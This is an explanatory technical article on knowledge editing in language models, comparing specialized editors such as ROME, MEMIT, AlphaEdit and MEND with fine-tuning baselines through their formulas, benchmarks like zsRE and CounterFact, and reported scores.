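# Do specialized knowledge-editing methods outperform well-tuned fine-tuning?

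## What does it mean to edit a fact in a language model, and how is an edit scored?

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns many facts from its training text, some of which are wrong from the start or go out of date when a government changes or a company moves. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is far too expensive. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the task roughly its present form. Their example is a small question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. They wanted it to answer "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded, without changing its other answers.

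The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Since 2021, researchers have built specialized editors for the same job, including KnowledgeEditor, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, and have presented them as clearly better than fine-tuning. Later studies dispute this, and who is right depends a good deal on what counts as a good edit.

### Facts as triples

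Researchers who study editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (s, r, o), such as (Gazi University, headquarters location, Ankara). To test whether a model holds this fact, they prompt it with the subject and relation, as in "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and measure the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. An edit is a request to replace the object. For example, one record in CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, replaces Ankara with Glasgow.

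This is a narrow idea of a fact. It has a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, as Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT. The triple also leaves out whatever follows from the change. An edit that places Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow implies that they are in Scotland, but the request doesn't include this and the three standard scores don't test for it.

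### The parts of a transformer, and how training changes them

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights (the numbers that training sets), and GPT-J has 28 layers and 6 billion. Both are old and small by now, but much of the evidence on editing comes from them. Each layer contains two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "University" can come to carry something about "Gazi". The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately: an up-projection matrix widens the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on the widened vector, and a down-projection matrix brings it back to its former width. The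 layer adds both results to the vector that came in. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, and leaving out a rescaling step,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

m(l) = W_proj · σ( W_fc · (h(l−1) + a(l)) )

where h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention, m(l) is the output of the MLP, σ is the nonlinear function, and W_fc and W_proj are the up- and down-projection matrices. The vector at the top of the stack is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have contributed. From that sum, at the last token of the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. ROME and MEMIT change nothing except W_proj, in one or a few chosen layers.

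Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by gradient descent on a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. For an edit, the natural loss is −log p(new object | prompt). If the model gives Glasgow a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient shows which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. The training program changes the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process until the loss is low enough or the steps run out. The experimenter chooses the size of the steps (the learning rate), how many to take, which layers to train, which tokens to include in the loss, and what other text to train on alongside the edit. "Fine-tuning" therefore covers many procedures, and testing an editing method against one of them provides little evidence about how it compares with the others.

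A common variant of fine-tuning is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, use it only to save computation. LoRA limits the rank of the change to W but does not by itself confine the change to one fact, because BA acts on every vector that passes through the layer.

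### The measures

De Cao and colleagues proposed four measures in 2021: how often the edit succeeds, how often the model also gives the new answer to equivalent questions, how many other predictions stay the same, and how much the model's test accuracy drops. Later papers use varying names for these measures but keep the same ideas.

*Efficacy* is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the very prompt used for the edit. *Generalization* is how often it gives the new answer to reworded prompts. *Locality*, which some papers call specificity, is how far the answers about facts that nobody edited stay as they were. The *edit score* combines these three as a harmonic mean,

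edit score = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/generalization + 1/locality)

which stays low as long as any one of the three is low. An editor cannot make up for wrecked neighbouring facts with a perfect record on the edits themselves.

That formula leaves out *capability*, which is the edited model's result on general tests compared with its result before editing. Common tests are MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. A model can have an excellent edit score and be much worse at everything else, and Gangadhar and Stratos leave the preservation of general capabilities for later work. The ROME and MEMIT papers include a more limited check of whether the edited model still writes readable text. They measure how varied its word sequences are, because a damaged model tends to produce strings like "baseball baseball baseball".

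### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the numbers come from two datasets. The older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), was originally built to train systems that pull facts out of sentences, not to test editing. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. They showed crowd workers four example sentences for a relation, with the subject masked and the answer underlined, and asked for a question that would fit all four. For the relation "educated at", this yields templates such as "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?". Other workers then tried to answer the questions, and the researchers discarded templates that failed this check. This left 1,192 templates for 120 relations and cost about $1,250. Combining the templates with facts from Wikidata, a public database, produced over 30 million examples.

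De Cao and colleagues chose the dataset because it has several templates for one relation, which supply human-written paraphrases. They made further paraphrases by translating questions into another language and back. KnowledgeEditor, their own editor, scored 86.5% on the machine-made paraphrases and 92.1% on the human-written ones, and they suspected that some of the machine-made ones no longer meant the same thing. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, tests locality with an unrelated question drawn at random. For an edit about the prime minister of the UK, that question might be which team Messi plays for.

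An edit can easily leave the answers to such questions unchanged. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME and six other editing procedures on zsRE with GPT-2 XL, all seven had locality scores between 23.2 and 24.9, compared with 24.2 for the unedited model. They concluded that the measure is not sensitive to damage, because damage is most likely among closely related subjects. Citing earlier work, they also objected that editing benchmarks often ask for answers to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

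The ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to try to fix both faults. Each record starts from a true triple in ParaRel, a collection of facts with hand-written prompt templates for each relation. Meng and colleagues replaced the true object with a false one drawn from the same relation's other objects in the collection, so that a city replaces a city. One template becomes the edit prompt, and two others for the same relation become the paraphrase prompts. To test locality, they queried Wikidata for other subjects that share the relation and the old object, and took ten prompts about those subjects. For Gazi University, the neighbours are other organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. An editor that makes "Glasgow" a likelier continuation of any sentence about headquarters will fail on these prompts.

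| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Requested object | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false; the truth is Ankara) |
| Edit prompt | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| Paraphrase prompt | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| Locality prompt | When did the wave hill walk off end | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in |
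| The edit succeeds if | "1958" is the model's top answer | "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" |

The last row matters a lot because zsRE requires the new answer to be the model's most probable one, while CounterFact only requires it to be more probable than the old answer. On CounterFact, a model that gives Istanbul 40%, Glasgow 2% and Ankara 1% would count as a success, though it would most likely answer Istanbul. The locality test reverses the comparison, so Ankara has to stay more probable than Glasgow for the neighbours.

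Both benchmarks are still used, for example in *MetaKE* (2026), but papers measure locality on zsRE in different ways. The MEMIT paper measures it as the share of unrelated questions the model answers correctly, so unedited GPT-J scores 27.0. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) measures it as the share of answers that match the model's answers before the edit, so an unedited model scores 100 by definition. Locality figures on zsRE from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking how each paper defines locality.

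### What an unedited model scores

The MEMIT paper reports that GPT-J, before any editing, scores 15.2 for efficacy, 17.7 for generalization and 83.5 for locality on CounterFact. The harmonic mean of these scores is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals (0.0658 + 0.0565 + 0.0120 = 0.1343), which is 22.3. The paper gives 22.4, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The plain average would have been 38.8.

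Unedited GPT-J has an edit score of about 22, even though its stability is perfect. Its efficacy is above zero because in about 15% of the records it already assigns the false object a higher probability than the true one. Its locality is 83.5 rather than 100 because it makes the same mistake on about one neighbour prompt in six. The baseline for an edited GPT-J's locality is therefore 83.5, though an edited model could score higher, since training on further facts may happen to correct some of those mistakes.

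### Why the three aims pull against each other

Gangadhar and Stratos describe two extremes of the conflict. A model can memorize the edit prompts and fail at everything else, or it can stay unchanged, with high locality but no edits. MEND has come close to both. In the ROME paper, a version of MEND trained on CounterFact and applied to GPT-2 XL one edit at a time scored 100.0 on efficacy, 97.0 on generalization and 5.5 on locality. Its overall edit score was 14.9, about half the unedited model's 30.5. In the MEMIT paper, MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J at once and scored 15.7, 18.5 and 83.0 on the same three measures. Comparison with the unedited model's scores shows that locality was high because MEND had changed almost nothing.

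Editing one fact can change others because they share the same weights. "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" pass through the same matrices and produce similar vectors, so a change that pushes the first towards Glasgow tends to push the second there too. To generalize, an edit has to affect prompts about the same subject that are worded differently, and to stay local, it must not affect prompts that have nearly the same words but a different subject. Nothing in a single training sentence marks the subject as the part that matters. Many specialized editing methods get around this because the person making the edit tells them which words are the subject, which plain fine-tuning doesn't require. Gangadhar and Stratos call knowing the subject a strong assumption and say that it gives those methods a significant advantage in locality.

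### One edit, many at once, or many in a row

The difficulty of editing depends heavily on how many edits a model has to take and in what order. In *single editing*, the researcher makes one edit, scores it, and restores the original weights before the next. In *batch editing*, the method computes one combined change from all the requests. In *sequential editing*, the researcher makes edits one after another on the same model without resetting it, so each edit has to still work after the later ones.

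An editing method's score can depend heavily on whether edits are made singly, in a batch or in sequence. The ROME paper reports an edit score of 91.5 for single edits to GPT-J, across 2,000 CounterFact records. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J one after another, and the score was 50.3. Their own method, MEMIT, which is designed for batches, made the same 10,000 edits at once and scored 85.8. Like ROME, though, MEMIT deteriorates when edits are made in sequence. *O-Edit* (2024) reports results for sequential CounterFact edits with MEMIT on Mistral-7B, a newer model: efficacy was 0.93 after 200 edits, 0.50 after 500 and 0.19 after 1,500, while locality fell from 0.41 to 0.05. The comparison with MEMIT's batch result is imperfect because the models differ, but the decline within Mistral-7B is large on its own.

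A claim that a specialized editor "outperforms fine-tuning" is incomplete without the setting and the measure. An editor might score higher than fine-tuning on single facts but lower when thousands are edited, or score higher on both but leave the model worse at arithmetic. Beating an untouched model, which scores 22, is not enough. The editor should be compared with fine-tuning on the same records and the same number of edits, with the learning rate, layers, loss and training data chosen as carefully as the editor's own settings. The comparison should also include time. In the MEMIT paper, 10,000 edits took MEMIT 7.44 hours and the fine-tuning baseline about 29 minutes.

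## How do the specialized editors write a fact?

Every specialized editor described here uses gradients, so these methods differ less from fine-tuning than you might expect from their names. The locate-then-edit methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, use gradient descent to find what a layer should output for the new fact, then compute the weight change with a formula. They also rely on a claim about where a model stores facts, which comes from an experiment called causal tracing. KnowledgeEditor and MEND start from the gradient that fine-tuning would use, and a second network turns it into a more targeted change.

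### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wanted to find out which of the vectors inside GPT-2 XL matter when the model recalls a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they gave the model the prompt and saved the vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors with which the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") enter the model. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of those vectors. The model lost most of its information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" fell.
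3. In the restored run, they added the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector saved from the clean run. The model computed everything after that point as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored vector carried information that the model needed for its answer. The size of the recovery is the vector's indirect effect,

indirect effect = p(answer | noise, one vector restored) − p(answer | noise)

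The researchers averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew, with ten noise samples for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject and layer 15 of 48, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, a rise of only about 6.5 points.) Restoring vectors in the top layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer from there.

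The vector at each layer is a running sum of attention and MLP outputs, so this result doesn't show which component caused the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring the output of a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs then raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

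They also restored a clean vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. They inferred from this that MLPs in the middle layers take a representation of the subject and add information about it stored in the model, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

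These averages don't fit every fact. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player", and for "Madame de Montesson" it was "Madame". ROME nevertheless writes every fact at the last subject token. Causal tracing also changes activations, not weights, so it can't establish that the weights of those MLPs store the fact. Meng and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis and built ROME to test it. They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which disputes the value of tracing for choosing a layer, gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J.

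### ROME: one fact in one matrix

ROME changes one MLP's down-projection matrix W, which maps an input vector k to Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that encodes the subject, and the output as a value v that encodes what the model knows about that subject. On this view, W approximately stores many key–value pairs, and training has set W to minimize the squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values. This is an assumption, because nobody can list the keys and values that a trained model has stored.

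To write a fact, ROME needs a key k* for the subject and a value v* that will make the model give the new answer. It finds the key by running the model on the subject's name and reading the vector that enters W at the name's last token. The text before the name affects this vector, so ROME averages it over short random texts placed before the name. The paper gives the number of these texts as 50 in one place and 20 in another. Leaving the random texts out lowered the edit score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1.

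ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a free vector z and adjusts z, in at most 20 steps, to lower −log p(new object | prompt). A penalty discourages changes in the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", so that an edit moving the Space Needle to Paris doesn't also change the prediction that it is a tower. The final z becomes v*. Fine-tuning would use the same log-probability loss for this edit, but at this stage ROME lowers it by changing one activation vector rather than the weights.

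It remains to change W so that k* produces v* while the other pairs suffer as little as possible. Formally, ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖² under the condition Ŵk* = v*. The original W minimizes the same error without the condition, which means that it satisfies

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The standard method for minimizing under a condition (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

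Ŵ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting one line from the other and writing C for KKᵀ gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. If C has an inverse, then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k* and requiring the result to be v* fixes the unknown vector:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the output the edit requires and the layer's current output. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix of rank one. This is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

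The stored keys K are unknown, but the formula needs only C, which measures how strongly keys vary in each direction. C's overall scale cancels, so an average over a sample is enough. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors taken from Wikipedia articles, using every token, not only names. They call C an uncentred covariance because they don't subtract the mean.

### A worked example

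Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged. The edit must map the key k* = (1,1) to the value v* = (1,3). C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, which means that ordinary text uses the first coordinate more heavily than the second.

Wk* is currently (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2). C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k* is 1.25. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives Λ = (0, 1.6). ROME therefore adds 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6) to the second row of W and leaves the first row unchanged.

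The smallest change that stores the same fact, measured by the sum of its squared entries, ignores C and adds (1,1) to the second row. Both changes turn (1,1) into (1,3), but they affect other keys differently:

| Input key | Output before the edit | After ROME | After the smallest plain change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the edited fact | (1,1) | (1,3) | (1,3) |
| (1,0), a common direction | (1,0) | (1,0.4) | (1,1) |
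| (0,1), a rarer direction | (0,1) | (0,2.6) | (0,2) |

The plain change disturbs both keys by 1, while ROME disturbs the common key by 0.4 and the rarer key by 1.6. Ordinary text uses the common key's direction more heavily, so its squared disturbance gets a weight of 4, and the rarer key's gets a weight of 1. The weighted total is 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2 for ROME and 4 + 1 = 5 for the plain change. ROME therefore does less damage on ordinary text overall, but more on inputs that mainly use the rarer key.

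A bare gradient step would also produce the plain change. For the squared error ½‖Wk* − v*‖², the gradient with respect to W is (Wk* − v*)k*ᵀ, and one step with a learning rate of ½ adds exactly (1,1) to the second row. In this simplified setting, ROME adds information about other inputs. It keeps the form of the gradient step but points the row vector along C⁻¹k* instead of k*, which shifts the change towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

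Real fine-tuning is more complicated than a single step on a single key, because its gradient sums over several tokens and optimizers such as Adam rescale the change for each weight. An experimenter can also give fine-tuning information about other inputs, by training on ordinary text alongside the edit or by penalizing changes to the model's outputs on that text. ROME's formula gives it an advantage over fine-tuning on the edit alone, but experiments are needed to measure how much of that advantage remains when fine-tuning also uses information about other inputs.

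### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME's condition covers one fact. To store thousands in one calculation, Meng and colleagues dropped the strict condition in MEMIT and minimized a sum of two errors instead:

λ · (average of ‖Ŵk − Wk‖² over ordinary keys k) + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

K₁ holds the keys of all the requested edits and V₁ their target values. The λ term penalizes changed outputs on ordinary text, and the other term penalizes edits that miss their targets. The sum is quadratic in Ŵ, so its minimum has a closed form. With C now standing for the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, and R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gaps, the change to W is

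Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

A typical λ is 15,000, which gives ordinary text the weight of 15,000 average keys, while each edit counts as one.

In the two-by-two example with λ = 1, MEMIT adds about (0.22, 0.89) to the second row. These numbers have the same one-to-four ratio as ROME's 0.4 and 1.6 but are smaller, so the second output for k* rises only to 2.11 instead of 3. For a single edit in one layer, MEMIT's change is always ROME's change multiplied by q/(λ + q), where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. MEMIT stores each fact only approximately so that it can balance many edits against each other and against ordinary text.

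If C is invertible, the sum has only one minimum, so gradient descent would reach the same matrix as the closed form, but more slowly.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range in which causal tracing showed a large role for MLPs. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a correction vector that, when added at layer 8 at the last subject token, makes the model predict the new object. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. It changes that layer's W to supply a sixth of the correction, reruns the model to measure what is still missing, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remainder, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. It has to rerun the model because a change in a lower layer alters the keys in the layers above. Meng and colleagues spread the edit because earlier work on fine-tuning had found that smaller weight changes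 do less harm.

### One objective behind ROME and MEMIT

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME, which edits single facts, and MEMIT, which edits batches, share what it calls the preservation–memorization objective. Both methods keep the outputs for ordinary keys as close as possible to what they were while making the edited keys produce their new values. ROME requires the edited keys to produce those values exactly, whereas MEMIT allows some error and trades it off against preservation.

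In ROME's derivation, WK can stand in for the unknown values V, so the quantity to minimize becomes ‖ŴK − WK‖², the change in the layer's outputs on ordinary keys. This is MEMIT's preservation term, apart from the weight λ. Spreading an edit over layers is separate from the objective, so a researcher can add it to ROME or leave it out of MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues left it out and made 1,000 single edits with each method. The two methods had the same edit score on GPT-J (92.34) and differed by less than one point on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B.

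Spreading the change across several layers matters more when facts are edited in batches. MEMIT still worked when confined to a single layer for batches of up to 1,024 edits on GPT-2 XL, 256 on Llama-2-7B and 4,096 on GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, using several layers improved the results on the two GPT models but not on Llama-2-7B.

If the objective is shared, ROME's exact condition should extend to batches as well. Gupta and colleagues derived this version and named it EMMET:

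Δ = R (K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀC⁻¹

With one edit, EMMET reduces to ROME. With many, the matrix in brackets can be very hard to invert accurately. For instance, two edits with almost the same key but different target values would require an enormous change to W. The researchers therefore added 0.1 to each diagonal entry of that matrix before inverting it. By a standard matrix identity, this gives the formula the same form as MEMIT's, with 0.1 in place of λ, so the stabilized EMMET no longer stores its edits exactly either. Given this shared form, it is not very surprising that EMMET and MEMIT perform similarly on batches of up to 10,000 edits.

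### AlphaEdit: changing only the unused directions

In MEMIT's sum, the term for new facts can outweigh the term that protects old ones, and the damage builds up when edits arrive in sequence. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes preventing this damage instead of penalizing it. If K₀ holds the keys of the knowledge to be preserved, any weight change Δ in the null space of K₀ (ΔK₀ = 0) leaves the layer's outputs for those keys unchanged.

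To find that space, AlphaEdit takes 100,000 preserved keys and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the preserved keys use it. AlphaEdit discards the directions in use, collects the rest as the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a change by P removes every part of it that would act on the discarded directions. The method then minimizes

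‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

in which ‖ΔP‖² keeps the change small and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them as little as possible. With R again standing for the gaps, the change that AlphaEdit adds to W is

R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Suppose that all the preserved keys in the earlier example lie along (1,0). P then blocks any change to the first column of W. If we ignore the penalty on size, AlphaEdit would add (0,2) to the second row, which changes it from (1,1) to (1,3) and leaves the output for (1,0) unchanged. But with the original C, whose entries were 4 and 1, the keys from text lie along both directions, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could change nothing.

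Real models resemble the second case. A matrix like K₀K₀ᵀ has a null space only if it has no inverse, and ROME's formula requires an inverse. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so 6,400 independent keys guarantee an inverse, and Gupta and colleagues report that their much larger samples always meet this condition. Fang and colleagues note in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and they treat every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01 as part of the null space. Their proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged holds for a true null space, but their method uses an approximate one in practice.

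*BetaEdit* (2026) measures how far the outputs for preserved keys drift as edits accumulate on Llama 3 8B. Under AlphaEdit, the drift grew with the number of edits and was often larger than under MEMIT, which does not guarantee that these outputs stay fixed. *BetaEdit* attributes this to AlphaEdit's null space being only approximate. As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out, AlphaEdit also computes the space only once, from a fixed set of preserved knowledge, so even a perfect projection would not protect keys unlike any in that set.

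According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), the projection also weakens the edit when the new fact's key lies largely in directions that preserved keys use, because P removes that part of the key. A lower threshold protects more old knowledge but leaves less room to write new facts, and a higher one does the reverse. AlphaEdit therefore still trades off old knowledge against new, with the balance set by the choice of threshold.

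### KnowledgeEditor and MEND: learning to edit

Meta-learned editors use a second network, trained on many example edits to learn which weight changes work, so they don't need a theory of where facts are stored. The obstacle is the size of this second network. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient with 100 million entries, and even a simple linear network would need about two trillion weights to turn that gradient into a rank-one change.

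The structure of gradients offers a way out. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is always a matrix of rank one,

∇W = δuᵀ

where u is the vector that enters W and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The 100 million entries therefore contain only 20,000 independent numbers, the entries of δ and u. For a whole sentence, the gradient is a sum of such products, one for each token. When W is a down-projection matrix, u is what ROME calls the key.

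De Cao and colleagues introduced KnowledgeEditor in 2021. It uses a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time. According to *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, this network reads the edit example and produces a rank-one mask over the gradient. The mask consists of two vectors, a and b, and the editor multiplies the gradient entry in row i and column j by aᵢbⱼ, so the network can strengthen or suppress whole rows and columns without outputting a separate number for each entry. In the two-by-two example, a mask with a = (1, 1) and b = (0.4, 1.6) would turn the plain change into ROME's.

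MEND works on the two vectors directly. For each token, a small network takes in u and δ, joined end to end, and outputs replacements ũ and δ̃ of the same sizes. The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W − α · (sum over tokens of δ̃ũᵀ)

with a step size α that MEND learns for each layer. To save memory, all matrices of the same shape share one editor network, with a learned scale and offset for each layer.

Before training, MEND's networks return their inputs unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary gradient steps. Training then teaches the networks when to depart from those steps, so comparing MEND with fine-tuning partly means comparing a learned gradient step with a plain one. When the networks started with random weights instead, edit success on a small GPT-2 model fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

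A round of training begins with an edit, a reworded version of its prompt and an unrelated input. MEND applies the edit and computes the loss

0.1 × (−log p(new answer | reworded prompt)) + KL(before ‖ after)

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edit has changed the model's predictions on the unrelated input. The training program then adjusts the editor networks to lower this loss, while the model's original weights stay fixed. On one GPU this takes less than a day, even for models with more than 10 billion weights.

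MEND thus trains directly for generalization and locality, while fine-tuning on a single edit prompt does not. But MEND learns locality from randomly drawn unrelated inputs, which seldom include close neighbours of the edited fact. This may explain why even the version trained on CounterFact did so badly on neighbouring subjects.

According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND trains on gradients from the unedited model, so its edits get worse as the weights move away from that state, until it can no longer edit at all. It also computes each edit in a batch separately and adds up the results, without accounting for interference between edits. The same survey describes MALMEN, a later editor with a trained network that can handle thousands of facts at once. *HiEdit* (2026) still uses the rank-one trick.

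### Three newer editors

Later comparisons with fine-tuning also include three newer systems. RLEdit is a meta-learned editor that uses reinforcement learning to train its network on whole sequences of edits, so that it learns to edit models that earlier edits have already changed. UltraEdit computes each weight change directly from the model's activations and gradients, without training an editor network. It rescales these activations and gradients using running statistics of past edits. WISE writes edits into a copy of one MLP matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each input, a routing rule selects either the copy or the original.

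### What each editor needs beforehand

The editors differ in how much someone has to prepare before the first edit:

| Editor | Position of the subject | Statistics from text | Training set of edits | Layers to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Yes | C, from 100,000 sampled keys | No | One, such as layer 18 in GPT-2 XL |
| MEMIT | Yes | C, for every edited layer | No | A range, such as 3 to 8 in GPT-J |
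| AlphaEdit | Yes | P, for every edited layer | No | A range, such as 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B |
| KnowledgeEditor | No | No | Yes | The weights to make editable |
| MEND | No | No | Yes | The weights to make editable, such as the MLPs in the last three layers of GPT models |
| Plain fine-tuning | No | No | No | Optional |

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, list three kinds of overhead that fine-tuning avoids: precomputed matrices for locate-then-edit methods, extra labelled data for meta-learned editors, and changes to the model's architecture for systems like WISE. The matrices C and P depend only on the model and the text sample, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them for any number of edits. A training set for MEND is harder to obtain, because it needs reworded prompts and should resemble the later edits. In the ROME paper, Meng and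 colleagues trained new versions of KnowledgeEditor and MEND for each benchmark, each on 10,000 records, to keep the comparison fair.

Comparisons of speed also depend on whether preparation time is counted. Meng and colleagues report about two seconds for a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL and about a tenth of a second for KnowledgeEditor or MEND, but the latter two are meta-learned editors that first need hours or days of training. At a saving of 1.9 seconds per edit, an editor that took ten hours to train would save time overall only after about 19,000 edits. Plain fine-tuning avoids that training, but someone still has to choose its learning rate, layers and stopping point, and a careful search for them on sample edits is also preparation.

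## Which fine-tuning baselines did the first editing papers use, and how did they score?

Fine-tuning entered editing research as a proposed solution, when *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) recommended a constrained form of it for changing facts. The MEND, ROME and MEMIT papers of 2021 and 2022 then used versions of fine-tuning as baselines and reported that their own editors did better. These comparisons are now dated, because the largest model in them has 20 billion weights and researchers have since found stronger ways to fine-tune. The comparisons still matter because later papers copied the baselines, often along with their settings, and adopted the conclusion that fine-tuning edits badly.

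### Fine-tuning with a bound on every weight

Zhu and colleagues wanted to change a chosen set of facts while the model kept all the others. Ideally, training would minimize the loss on the changed facts on condition that the average loss on the unchanged ones rose by no more than a small amount. Enforcing that condition is expensive, because it involves all the unchanged facts. If the weights barely move, however, the model's outputs should barely move either. So they put the limit on the weights:

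minimize (1/m) · Σ L(x; θ), subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖∞ ≤ δ

The sum runs over the m training texts for the changed facts, L is the loss, θ₀ holds the original weights and θ the new ones. The expression ‖θ − θ₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single weight. After each step of the optimizer Adam, the program moves every weight that has gone too far back to the edge of its permitted range:

θ ← θ₀ + min(max(θ − θ₀, −δ), δ)

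With δ = 0.002, a weight that started at 0.300 has to stay between 0.298 and 0.302. Limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change gave less stable results than limiting each weight.

They tested the method mainly on BERT-Base and BERT-Large, older models with 110 and 340 million weights that fill in a hidden word instead of continuing a text. One of their two benchmarks came from T-REx, a collection of 34,039 facts with an average of 38 training sentences per fact. The test question was always worded differently from the training sentences, so accuracy on changed facts measures generalization, although the model had usually seen the new fact in several wordings.

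The choice of δ made a large difference. These are the results for changing 32 facts by training only the lowest layer of BERT-Base, which knew 28.85% of the facts beforehand:

| Bound δ | Accuracy on changed facts (%) | Accuracy on unchanged facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63 | 27.78 |
| 0.002 | 58.13 | 23.51 |
| 0.004 | 71.25 | 17.69 |
| None | 75.00 | 0.30 |

Training on 32 new facts without a bound erased nearly everything else the model knew. Results improved when Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT-Base on the original facts, which raised its accuracy to 50.50%. Training the top layer with a bound then gave 77.84% accuracy on the changed facts and 43.40% on the rest, compared with 82.50% and 1.12% without a bound.

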